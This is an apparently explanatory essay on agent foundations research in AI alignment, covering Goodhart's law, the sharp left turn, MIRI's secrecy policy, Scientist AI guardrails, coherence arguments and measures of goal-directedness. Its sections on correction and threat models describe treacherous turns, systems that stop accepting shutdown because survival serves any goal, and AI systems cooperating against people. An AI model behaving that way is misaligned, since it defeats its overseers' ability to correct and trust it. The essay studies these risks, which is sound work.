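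Real engineers also learned to build rockets by testing them. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2023) discusses a SpaceX rocket that blew up before it reached orbit. As far as Mowshowitz knew, nobody was hurt, and the company would try again after repairing the launch pad. But SpaceX's engineers already knew Newton's laws and how orbits work. The launch helped them find out whether their hardware could reach orbit.

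An earlier version of the analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, similarly distinguishes between building a vehicle that can safely leave the Earth, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, people in 1400 could not have reached the Moon with better mathematics alone, because they also lacked chemistry, materials science and precision engineering. Which research is most urgent depends on what is missing. The rocket analogy shows that the missing part could be theory, but it gives no reason to think this is true of AI.

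Evolution is a harder case for Yudkowsky's side, since it produced intelligent minds without any theory of them. In his 2018 update, Nate Soares concedes that people could reach AGI in the same way, and considers this a reason to worry. Evolution selected genomes only for how well they spread, yet humans want ice cream and video games, and invented birth control. Gradient descent might also produce a capable system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it to pursue. This is good evidence that making a mind is easier than giving it a particular goal, but weaker evidence about what will happen in AI development, because developers can notice an unwanted goal and change the training, which evolution could not do.

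### Definitions that hold up under optimization

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives a more direct argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from Goodhart's law, which he illustrates with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and big lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight. Similarly, an AI system trained on human judgements of what is good learns to produce what looks good to people. The difference between looking good and being good is usually small, but a powerful optimizer can find the cases where it is enormous.

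Wentworth thinks the right definition can prevent this. He calls a mathematical formulation a "True Name" if it continues to work as intended under heavy optimization. His example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its engineers make sure the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still extracts the secrets with more complicated statistics. If the leak instead has zero mutual information with the internal signals, no adversary can learn anything about those signals from it.

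A small example shows the difference. Suppose that the secret X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and that the device leaks Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero if their covariance is zero. Writing E for the average, the covariance is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

An adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows X is either −1 or 1, so an engineer who checks only the correlation will wrongly conclude that the device is secure. Mutual information measures how much the leak reduces the adversary's uncertainty on average. Before the leak, the uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Afterwards it is 0 bits in one third of cases and 1 bit in the other two thirds, which averages 0.667 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. The leak raises the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly from one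 in three to two in three.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, the coins appear to share 0.918 bits of information although they are independent. In a physical device, the true value will never be exactly zero either.

The reply is that Goodhart's law concerns generalization and not approximation. Suppose that u is the true value of each option, v is the measure that stands in for it, and the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the best option according to v, and b the best according to u. Then

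u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

If options have values from 0 to 100 and a measure of those values is never wrong by more than 3 points, the option it scores highest is at most 6 points worse than the best one, no matter how hard the optimizer searches. Goodhart's law therefore causes serious harm only if the measure is badly wrong somewhere, usually far from the cases on which people checked it.

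This answers the objection but also weakens Wentworth's conclusion. A stand-in doesn't have to be exactly right if its error is small for every option the optimizer can reach. Gradient descent could in principle produce such a stand-in without anyone finding the right definition. But nobody could establish that the error is small for all those options by checking familiar cases, so a definition that supports proofs has an advantage.

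Even a proof applies only to the system as modelled. Another commenter points out that engineers may overlook an output, such as the device's vibrations. Knowing about mutual information may prompt them to look for such outputs, but the concept does not identify them.

It may also be unclear why trying to define human values leads to studying agents. A reader who asked about this got an imagined conversation in reply, about two people who both want an apple. To say mathematically what it means for Alice, one of the two, to want the apple, we might give her a utility function. But a standard utility function depends on variables in her model of the world, so we then have to explain what makes one of those variables refer to an actual apple. Another reader replied that ordinary AI researchers work with "agents", "actions" and "rewards" without defining them this carefully. Both points can be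 right, because a loosely defined term causes little trouble until a strong optimizer exploits it.

Wentworth admits that people sometimes find working solutions by accident. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had robust mathematical models of either. People saw that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, was secure long before anyone could prove it. But they also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously. He worries that AI failures will look fine at first, so without the right definition nobody will notice them until it is too late.

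### Useful or indispensable

Defenders of HRAD have sometimes meant different things by calling it important. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for it in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

| Case | What the research has to deliver | What the case is meant to show | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that bears on AI safety | HRAD is useful | It may also advance AI capabilities |
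| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about minds and agency, with or without a precise theory | HRAD is indispensable | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may be too far removed from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | HRAD is indispensable | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
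| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | HRAD is indispensable | The same, and the theory would have to cover every system |

Rice and Manheim call a theory imprecise if it may give good predictions about its own subject but breaks down when someone tries to derive much else from it. Rohin Shah objects that HRAD's theories will always be imprecise in this sense, but getting from a theory of rationality to machine learning and then to AGI takes more than one step.

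Precise specification and prediction differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced AI system will act. Such a theory protects people only if developers choose a design it covers. Prediction requires a theory that works for every advanced AI system, so that people can check even a network trained by gradient descent and it no longer matters how developers build their systems.

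Prediction in the literal sense is impossible, because no general procedure can answer every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. Computer scientists have known this since the 1950s. Wentworth, the only researcher Rice and Manheim name as working towards prediction, has a more modest goal. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas behaves without tracking every molecule. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who defends HRAD on these grounds, although some critics seem to think MIRI does.

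They summarize the logic as a Boolean expression, a statement made up of simpler ones joined by "and" and "or". HRAD is promising if AI safety matters, and research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the following is true:

- even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI;
- people can find a precise theory of rationality and can use it to help align AGI;
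- people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of arbitrary agents.

The expression leaves out incidental utility, which does not depend on other research failing. Suppose research on machine learning has a 50% chance of making AI safe, and HRAD would succeed in 10% of the cases where that research fails. Doing both raises the chance of success to 55%, which makes HRAD useful but far from indispensable.

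Even if every part of the expression is true, it doesn't follow that aligning AI requires HRAD. Some approach that is neither HRAD nor current machine learning research might work, and Dewey notes that MIRI's leaders left some room for this. To show that HRAD is indispensable, its defenders have to show that every alternative will fail, which they can't do by proving theorems about agents. The deconfusion case is somewhat easier to defend if "deconfusion" covers any research that makes people less confused, including experiments on neural networks, but then it is no longer an argument for HRAD in particular.

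### Designing without a complete description

One objection to the premise that designers will make many mistakes without a satisfying description of reasoning is that engineers often need much less. A commenter on Dewey's post gives the example of software in which several processes share data. Programmers easily let two processes change the data in the wrong order, or leave both waiting for each other forever. Computer scientists therefore developed temporal logics, which let programmers state exactly that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. Such a statement doesn't cover the program's speed or user interface, but it helps programmers avoid one kind of mistake. The commenter offers the example in support of HRAD, and it does show that partial formal theories can be useful, but it also suggests that designers can do without a complete one.

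Dewey's alternative, which draws heavily on the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This would not require solving the theory of knowledge first. To reach a very harmful decision, such a system would have to go through a series of steps that people endorse. It would pick up their rules of thumb and sanity checks along with their explicit logic, and it could consult them in unfamiliar situations.

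One critic answered that this approach looked promising partly because few people had examined it. If developers forbid their system to use methods that its overseers don't understand, a competitor without that restriction may overtake them. Christiano replied that his ideas were easier to criticize than MIRI's because he was already writing code for them. He also thought that many of the problems in his approach, such as how to make learned hypotheses reliable, would come up in MIRI's, and that researchers should concentrate on the problems the two approaches share.

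Soares defends the premise by arguing that methods for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem will be hard to improvise late in development, and that developers with only an empirical understanding will have to guess at many important design decisions. This is plausible, but guessing is disastrous only if it leads to mistakes that are serious and stay hidden.

### How much a small mistake matters

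Dewey quotes Christiano to argue against the premise that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. A system needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictures the right interpretation of human preferences as a point inside a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. A system anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do without manipulating the answer, so over time it moves towards the centre.

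Soares changes the premise to say that many mistakes that seem small early in the design process can make a system extremely hard to align. He compares them to the decision in the early 1970s that text in the programming language C would end with a special marker instead of starting with its length. A careless program can therefore copy more text than it has room for and overwrite other data, which is still a major source of security holes.

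But Soares does not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe. He thinks a flawed system will most likely fail to work. It may also be so obviously misaligned that its developers know not to deploy it, but can't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. This is much weaker than Dewey's wording. A team that stops because it is stuck has harmed no one, so the danger is that it loses patience or that a less careful team carries on.

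Wentworth's point about approximation helps show where the two sides disagree. Christiano's crater exists if the system's picture of human preferences is roughly right in every situation it can bring about, or if the system reliably asks before it enters a situation where the picture is wrong. Neither condition requires a perfect definition. The crater gives no protection if the system is right only about familiar situations and acts confidently in the rest. Experiments could at least partly determine which of these is true of trained systems.

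### Correcting mistakes along the way

In the rocket dialogue, Alfonso plans to keep the Moon in view and correct his course as he goes. Beth fears that steering fins will stop working high above the Earth, so a rocket nearly on course could still adjust but one badly off course could not turn round. The corresponding worry for AI is that a sufficiently capable system will not let people correct it.

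In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two. The difference matters for Dewey's case because people may have repaired every earlier system and still be unable to repair the final one.

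Yudkowsky (2016) discussed this with someone who thought it was an empirical question which learning problems would be hard. He was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the stage at which failure is unacceptable. If simple systems behave badly, optimists can say that more predictive power will fix it. Even if they are right, he was not sure that the world would last until systems had that power. People can experiment on weaker systems, but that helps only to the extent that the results carry over to stronger ones.

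Dewey thinks some informative failures will probably happen early, before systems are extremely powerful. Researchers looking for such failures could then recognize that they need better theory and start developing it. He makes an exception for what Nick Bostrom calls treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well until it is capable enough to stop without risk to itself. Early systems would not display these failures, and other failures might appear too rarely or too late to be useful.

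Experience with current models partly supports both sides. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which its author presents as intuitions, reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But alignment has not improved as fast as the stakes have risen, and problems such as robustness against deliberate attacks remain. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) roughly estimates that 10% to 20% of the necessary work is done. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still doubts that people will finish in time.

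These are informal judgements, but they count against the view that people learn nothing about alignment by trial and error. They provide little evidence about treacherous turns, since a model that was behaving well only until it had a chance to defect would also score well. For failures that people can see and repair in time, conceptual work is one useful method among several. The claim that it must come first is most plausible for failures that stay hidden until nobody can correct the system.

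Learning from weaker systems also has a drawback, because someone has to build them. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies advance quickly in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. A passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* adds that the field gave up clarity about AGI to fit in with the concepts of machine learning. Theorists have had to consider the same risk. According to Rice and Manheim, Wei Dai gave the danger of speeding up AI capabilities as one reason he stopped working on decision theory.

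## Which threats the research covers and which it leaves out

Defenders of agent foundations say it should help against many different failures. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that the field is actually based on one threat model, in which methods that people find by trial and error, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, suddenly stop working as AI becomes more capable. The essay's author considers this relatively unlikely but takes it seriously, and mainly objects that the field assumes almost nothing else about future systems, not even that they will be neural networks.

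### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point begin to handle situations far outside its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It won't need to be trained for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being naturally selected for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time. The change doesn't require the system to redesign itself, since humans outdo other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

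He imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that their operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, what the systems learned about accurate reasoning still works in new situations. Their willingness to be shut down does not last, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

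Soares explains the difference by arguing that systems learn the same lessons about how to think from many kinds of training, much as the same rules of arithmetic apply whatever people are counting. Systems that improve therefore tend to converge on the same skills. But those skills can serve any goal, and Soares sees nothing comparably strong that pulls a system towards the goal its developers wanted.

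One objection is that training provides this pull, since a system learns from each correction something about what people want as well as how to achieve it. In a follow-up post, Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. Humans get much of their ability from culture and textbooks, and an AI system could similarly gain skills without learning anything about what its developers want. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do on their own and how much people will supervise them. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

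Soares admits that, inconveniently, most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. Either a technical understanding of intelligence or systems that passed certain capability levels without a sharp left turn could change his mind, though he can't specify those levels in advance. Good scores on alignment tests would not, since he expects scores to improve before the turn. He may be right, but this leaves his case resting mostly on the comparison with human evolution and the argument about skills and goals. A commenter on the essay about deep learning adds that nobody, including Soares, has clearly described the failure, so work meant to address it might not succeed.

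In Shah's terms, the sharp left turn has a fairly detailed risk model but only a sketch of a development model, because Soares doesn't specify how developers will train the system. Soares and Fallenstein did not derive the problems in their 2014 agenda from the sharp left turn, which was described eight years later. Still, Soares now judges alignment plans by whether they address it, and the research would be much less urgent if capabilities and alignment improved together in small steps that people could check. The label "threat-agnostic" is therefore accurate about the details of the failure but misleading about the general kind of failure the research is meant to address.

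### Five kinds of risk

Agent foundations research does not assume a particular cause for an agent's harmful goal, which could come from a badly chosen reward, faulty generalization or a mistake the agent makes while changing itself. The research is still more useful against some kinds of harm from AI than others.

A theory of agency would help most with the threat of misaligned goals. Soares considers a system meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He thinks nobody knows how to build one that would keep this goal after a sharp left turn, even though diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice and the system would not have to accept correction. Developers could reward it for making diamond-like things in training, but that would not determine what it pursues once it understands far more. A theory could help by explaining how a goal refers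 to something in the world and how the system can keep that goal when its concepts change.

Accidents in weak systems often involve no goal. An image classifier meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, because the drains are easier to see. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, thinks more powerful systems could also rely on a simple stand-in that fails when the situation changes. He helped create a benchmark in which the training images show faces with words written on them that match their expressions. Later images include mismatches, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". A good algorithm detects that it could have learned either of two rules and prompts a person to say which one is right.

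Soares thinks this is worth building but sees little in it that would help direct a highly capable system. His colleague Rob Bensinger compares the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. If Armstrong is right, some alignment research will help with ordinary accidents, but that research deals with concepts and ambiguous data and has little need for a theory of agents.

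The theory offers little protection against misuse and could make it worse. Soares thinks it is harder to aim an AGI at anything than to decide where to aim it. A method for aiming an AGI would also work for a dictator or a terrorist. It could help developers build systems that reliably refuse such users, but only if the developers wanted to.

Some of MIRI's decision theory bears on conflict between AI systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. MIRI's researchers studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself, and a program that always defects cannot exploit it. AI systems with different owners might avoid a destructive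 conflict this way. But this works only if the players are simple enough for others to prove things about them, and large trained networks are not. AI systems that cooperate well with one another could also do so in ways that harm people.

People could also lose influence gradually, by handing over decisions to AI systems that are faster or cheaper. This doesn't require any system to have a harmful goal, and many of the causes are economic and political. A theory of agency could at least help people recognize what they are losing. For example, Soares asks which ways of translating an AI system's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation. Someone who hears only manipulative explanations may approve every decision without controlling any of them. But understanding manipulation would not remove the competitive pressure to hand decisions over.

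### Systems designed not to be agents

Some researchers want to avoid the dangers of misaligned agents by building powerful AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, called Scientist AI. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to give the probable answers to questions. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

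Bengio and colleagues describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they suggest several ways to keep it out of an AI system. Developers would choose a training objective that does not depend on how the system's answers affect the real world. The system could also make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This guards against self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that helps the predicted candidate win.

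In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal argument for the part of the system that makes predictions, the Predictor. They want to prevent "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. A system could acquire it by imitating human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, or by being rewarded for answers that people like. The Predictor's training data would therefore record most statements as claims that somebody made, and use a separate form for facts such as direct measurements. The Predictor would then treat a plea not to be switched off as evidence about whoever wrote it, instead of imitating it.

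Training also has to be "consequence-invariant". It may depend on a fixed set of data and on the probabilities the system starts from, but never on what happened after someone used an answer. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm with the risk of giving no answer. It measures each risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If the risk is 5% with the answer and 1% without it, the difference is

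ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.65

A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold this answer.

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to make coordinated mistakes on many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare before training and that training does not directly reward becoming one.

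A simplified example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that harm requires 20 particular mistakes, each with an independent one in ten chance. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. But if one Predictor in a million had a hidden goal that led to all 20 mistakes, the chance would be at least one in a million. So it matters whether a network can learn to predict very well without acquiring such a goal. This question is close to Demski and Garrabrant's problem of subsystem alignment.

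The 2026 paper mostly avoids the need for a theory of agency to show that a system lacks it. It defines a dangerous Predictor by how likely the Predictor is to cause harm when someone deploys it behind the guardrail. Consequence-invariance is a property of the training process, and engineers can check it without deciding what counts as an agent. Controlling the training process can keep goals out of a network without a test of the finished system, as long as engineers know every way the network could acquire them. Nobody has a complete list of those ways, and Bengio and colleagues note that implicit agency may not be visible in a system's stated outputs. A theory of agency could help to complete the list or provide a test of the finished system.

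The research could also help with systems that combine a predictor with other components. If such a system needs any agency, for instance for creative thought, Bengio and colleagues would put it in separate code that people can inspect, and use the Predictor, which is not meant to be an agent, to screen what that code does. Their guarantees cover only misalignment that arises within the Predictor. They exclude misuse and errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they do not stop anyone from building an agent around the Predictor. By Flint's definition, the whole could be an optimizing system even if the Predictor alone is not.

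Soares objected to an earlier plan of this kind by Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing AI into narrow services without goals about the future. Soares expects such services to be too weak to matter, unless one is capable enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also thinks making an AI system reliably truthful would be harder than making it maximize diamond, because truth is a more complicated concept. In the 2026 design, the Predictor is honest if its answers match the probabilities that the data support, regardless of their effects, so honesty is not a goal it pursues. Soares's objection therefore applies only if a sufficiently good predictor develops goals anyway.

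Something more dangerous might also quickly follow a safe predictor. In a discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one participant argued that an AI system that only answers questions is a short step from a harmful agent but a long way from a beneficial one. Another replied that such a system would let people run experiments and give them time to take safety seriously after learning that superintelligence was possible.

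### Research that could speed up AI

A better understanding of agents could also help people build them sooner. Wei Dai feared this when he gave up most of his work on decision theory. He thought that even a complete solution would leave so many other problems that people would have at most a tiny chance of building safe AI directly, but that the right decision theory might be what some dangerous design was missing. He therefore considered the work harmful if it made unsafe AI even slightly more likely to arrive before people could emulate human brains on computers or enhance human intelligence. Another participant in the discussion answered that research could raise the risk in the short term and still lower it in the long run. He guessed that the chance of never solving the problem was about 95% with early research and 97% without it.

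In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares explained the risk of publishing with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 lies between 2 and 3. It shows how large an error could be but does not make calculations faster, so a similar insight about alignment would be safe to publish. Probability theory is not enough by itself to recognize cats in pictures, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so a similar insight could be risky to publish. Soares could not tell in advance which one a theory of alignment would resemble.

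MIRI had other reasons for keeping its research private. Its researchers reported that they could think more freely that way, and Soares doubted that half-finished ideas would help outsiders much. He also acknowledged that publishing would be less dangerous if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, since the theory would have little time to affect AI capabilities. This makes it hard to criticize the research as both useless to deep learning engineers and likely to speed them up, though it could still help someone working on a different design.

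Secrecy made MIRI's claims harder to check. In the 2018 update, Soares announced that he had solved the original tiling agents problem and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". He also wrote that some colleagues hoped the new research would lead to ways of attacking all the basic alignment problems, but readers could not examine the work behind that hope. Soares expected secrecy to reduce feedback from other researchers and make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support, and he thought MIRI would probably face these drawbacks in full.

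Before the policy, Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion as Christiano's, so he distrusted how promising Christiano's approach seemed. After 2018, readers had the same reason to be cautious about MIRI's unpublished work.

Some arguments from computer security favor the opposite policy of prompt and full disclosure. According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, critics of OpenAI's approach to publishing its language models drew on these arguments. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, because they believed it helps to imitate what a malicious user might do, and they published the code. The comparison with MIRI is imperfect because defenders can repair a published security flaw, while an unfinished theory may give them nothing to repair. But publishing the theory would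 have let outsiders find mistakes in it.

Dai later extended his concern to practical safety research. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved. He argues that solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, which brings AGI closer. Many problems in agent foundations are hard for outsiders to understand, so his argument is a reason to work on them, unless the results also help people build AGI.

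*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* defends nearly the opposite view, that earlier capabilities research gives people more time for effective work on alignment. Its author had studied AI strategy and kept doubting that any of the theory would be useful, because so much depended on what AGI would look like. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warns that most of the ways research is supposed to help alignment have not happened yet. People can therefore argue for either conclusion, and researchers will be tempted to choose whichever favours their own work.

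## What agents and goals are

Agent foundations researchers often model a powerful AI system as an expected utility maximizer. Nobody knows how people will build such a system, so this model needs a justification, and the usual one is the coherence argument. According to this argument, if an agent's choices don't fit any utility function, some series of offers will leave it worse off by its own standards. Proponents conclude that capable agents, which avoid such losses, should behave like expected utility maximizers.

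### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. It then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It holds A again but is three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

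The money pump works only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. An agent that sees where the swaps lead can refuse the first one, even though its preferences are still circular.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) raises a deeper objection. Every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can rank whole histories of the world and not just the item the agent ends up with. For example, the function can assign 1 to the history the agent brings about and 0 to every other history. The agent in the example then gets what it wants by paying 3 dollars to go round in a circle. A robot that only twitches is also a perfect utility maximizer, since it prefers histories in which it twitches. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a classic theorem by the statistician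 Leonard Savage, which derives a utility function and beliefs from an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit both to an agent that acts purely at random.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks a different step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Expected utility theory requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers A to "A minus a dollar" but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A minus a dollar, which leaves it worse off than when it started. Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this with a simple rule: never choose something worse than an option it turned down earlier. Having given up A, it refuses A minus a dollar and keeps B. Its preferences are still incomplete, and nobody can pump it. (Thornley has since proposed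 using incomplete preferences to build agents that accept being shut down.)

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences often have a reason to commit to a policy that makes their preferences complete. Suppose an agent cares about apples and pears, has no fixed rate of exchange between them, and accepts a trade only if it loses neither. A coin toss will decide whether someone offers it 3 pears for an apple or 3 apples for a pear. The agent would refuse either offer. If it committed before the toss to accept whichever offer came, it would gain one apple and one pear on average. An agent that plans ahead therefore has some reason to make its preferences complete, but that reason depends on which offers it expects.

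If people know beforehand which outcomes an agent cares about, such as money or the number of tests passed, the coherence argument still gives them reason to expect that a capable agent won't waste those things on choices that undo each other. But it doesn't show that a capable system will care about outcomes in the world at all. Support for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the fact that developers train systems to finish long tasks. The argument also doesn't give people a way to tell whether a given system has a goal.

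### Agents as systems that would have acted otherwise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer to that problem is the intentional stance. People are justified in treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this helps them predict what it will do. For example, asking what a good player would want is a much easier way to predict a chess program's next move than tracing the program's calculations. But how much the stance helps depends on what the observer already knows, so it isn't a definite test.

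*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that people can test by experiment: agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had changed. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

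Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change the rules. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse should switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse slips three quarters of the time. If both rules change, it should go right again. A mouse that switches in the first two cases and not in the last is responding to the effect of its actions on its chance of getting cheese.

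The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, for example through many repeated trials. Changing the ice during a single run, after the mouse has formed its habits, shows nothing about its goals. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from the mechanisms that determine them, such as how slippery the ice is and what rule the mouse follows. Their algorithms use experiments on the mechanisms to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve, so the researcher doesn't have to assume in advance where the agent is.

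This definition separates agents from thermostats, which Alex Flint's definition of optimization did not. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems the same way. A system trained by reinforcement learning usually won't adapt once its weights are fixed, so the agent is the training process, not the finished network.

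Language models are a less clear case. Their weights are fixed too, but if a user tells a model that two commands have swapped their effects, it may swap its choices and so pass the test without retraining. It could easily pass for some changes and fail for others, which fits poorly with a yes-or-no definition.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes another approach, which ignores how the system came about. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions by someone who cannot see the full state of the world. A machine counts as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about such a problem and its outputs as a solution. This doesn't require experiments on the machine's history, but even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the world, though those actions exist only in the interpretation.

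### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They follow Dennett more literally and ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(d) − ln(1/k))]

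The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, k is the number of options, and π′(d) is the probability that a prediction π′ gave to d in that situation. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues derive the predictions π′ from the goal. For each possible level of success at the goal, they take the behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure can therefore be used to identify clumsy agents as well as perfect ones.

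Their example is another mouse, this time without ice, that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, which are equally likely. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal is then also 80%, and its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

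The same calculation gives these scores for other mice, and for a different goal:

| Behaviour | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

Doubling every utility does not change a system's MEG score, and a system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither could easily do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between two options to 6.9 for ten such choices, so comparing tasks of different lengths requires care.

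The last row shows that Shah's objection still applies. A mouse that always goes left looks aimless if we assume its goal is cheese, but perfectly goal-directed if we assume its goal is the left square. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. If the class is large enough, any fixed habit will look deliberate under some goal in it. The score is therefore informative only if people choose a limited class before they see the behaviour.

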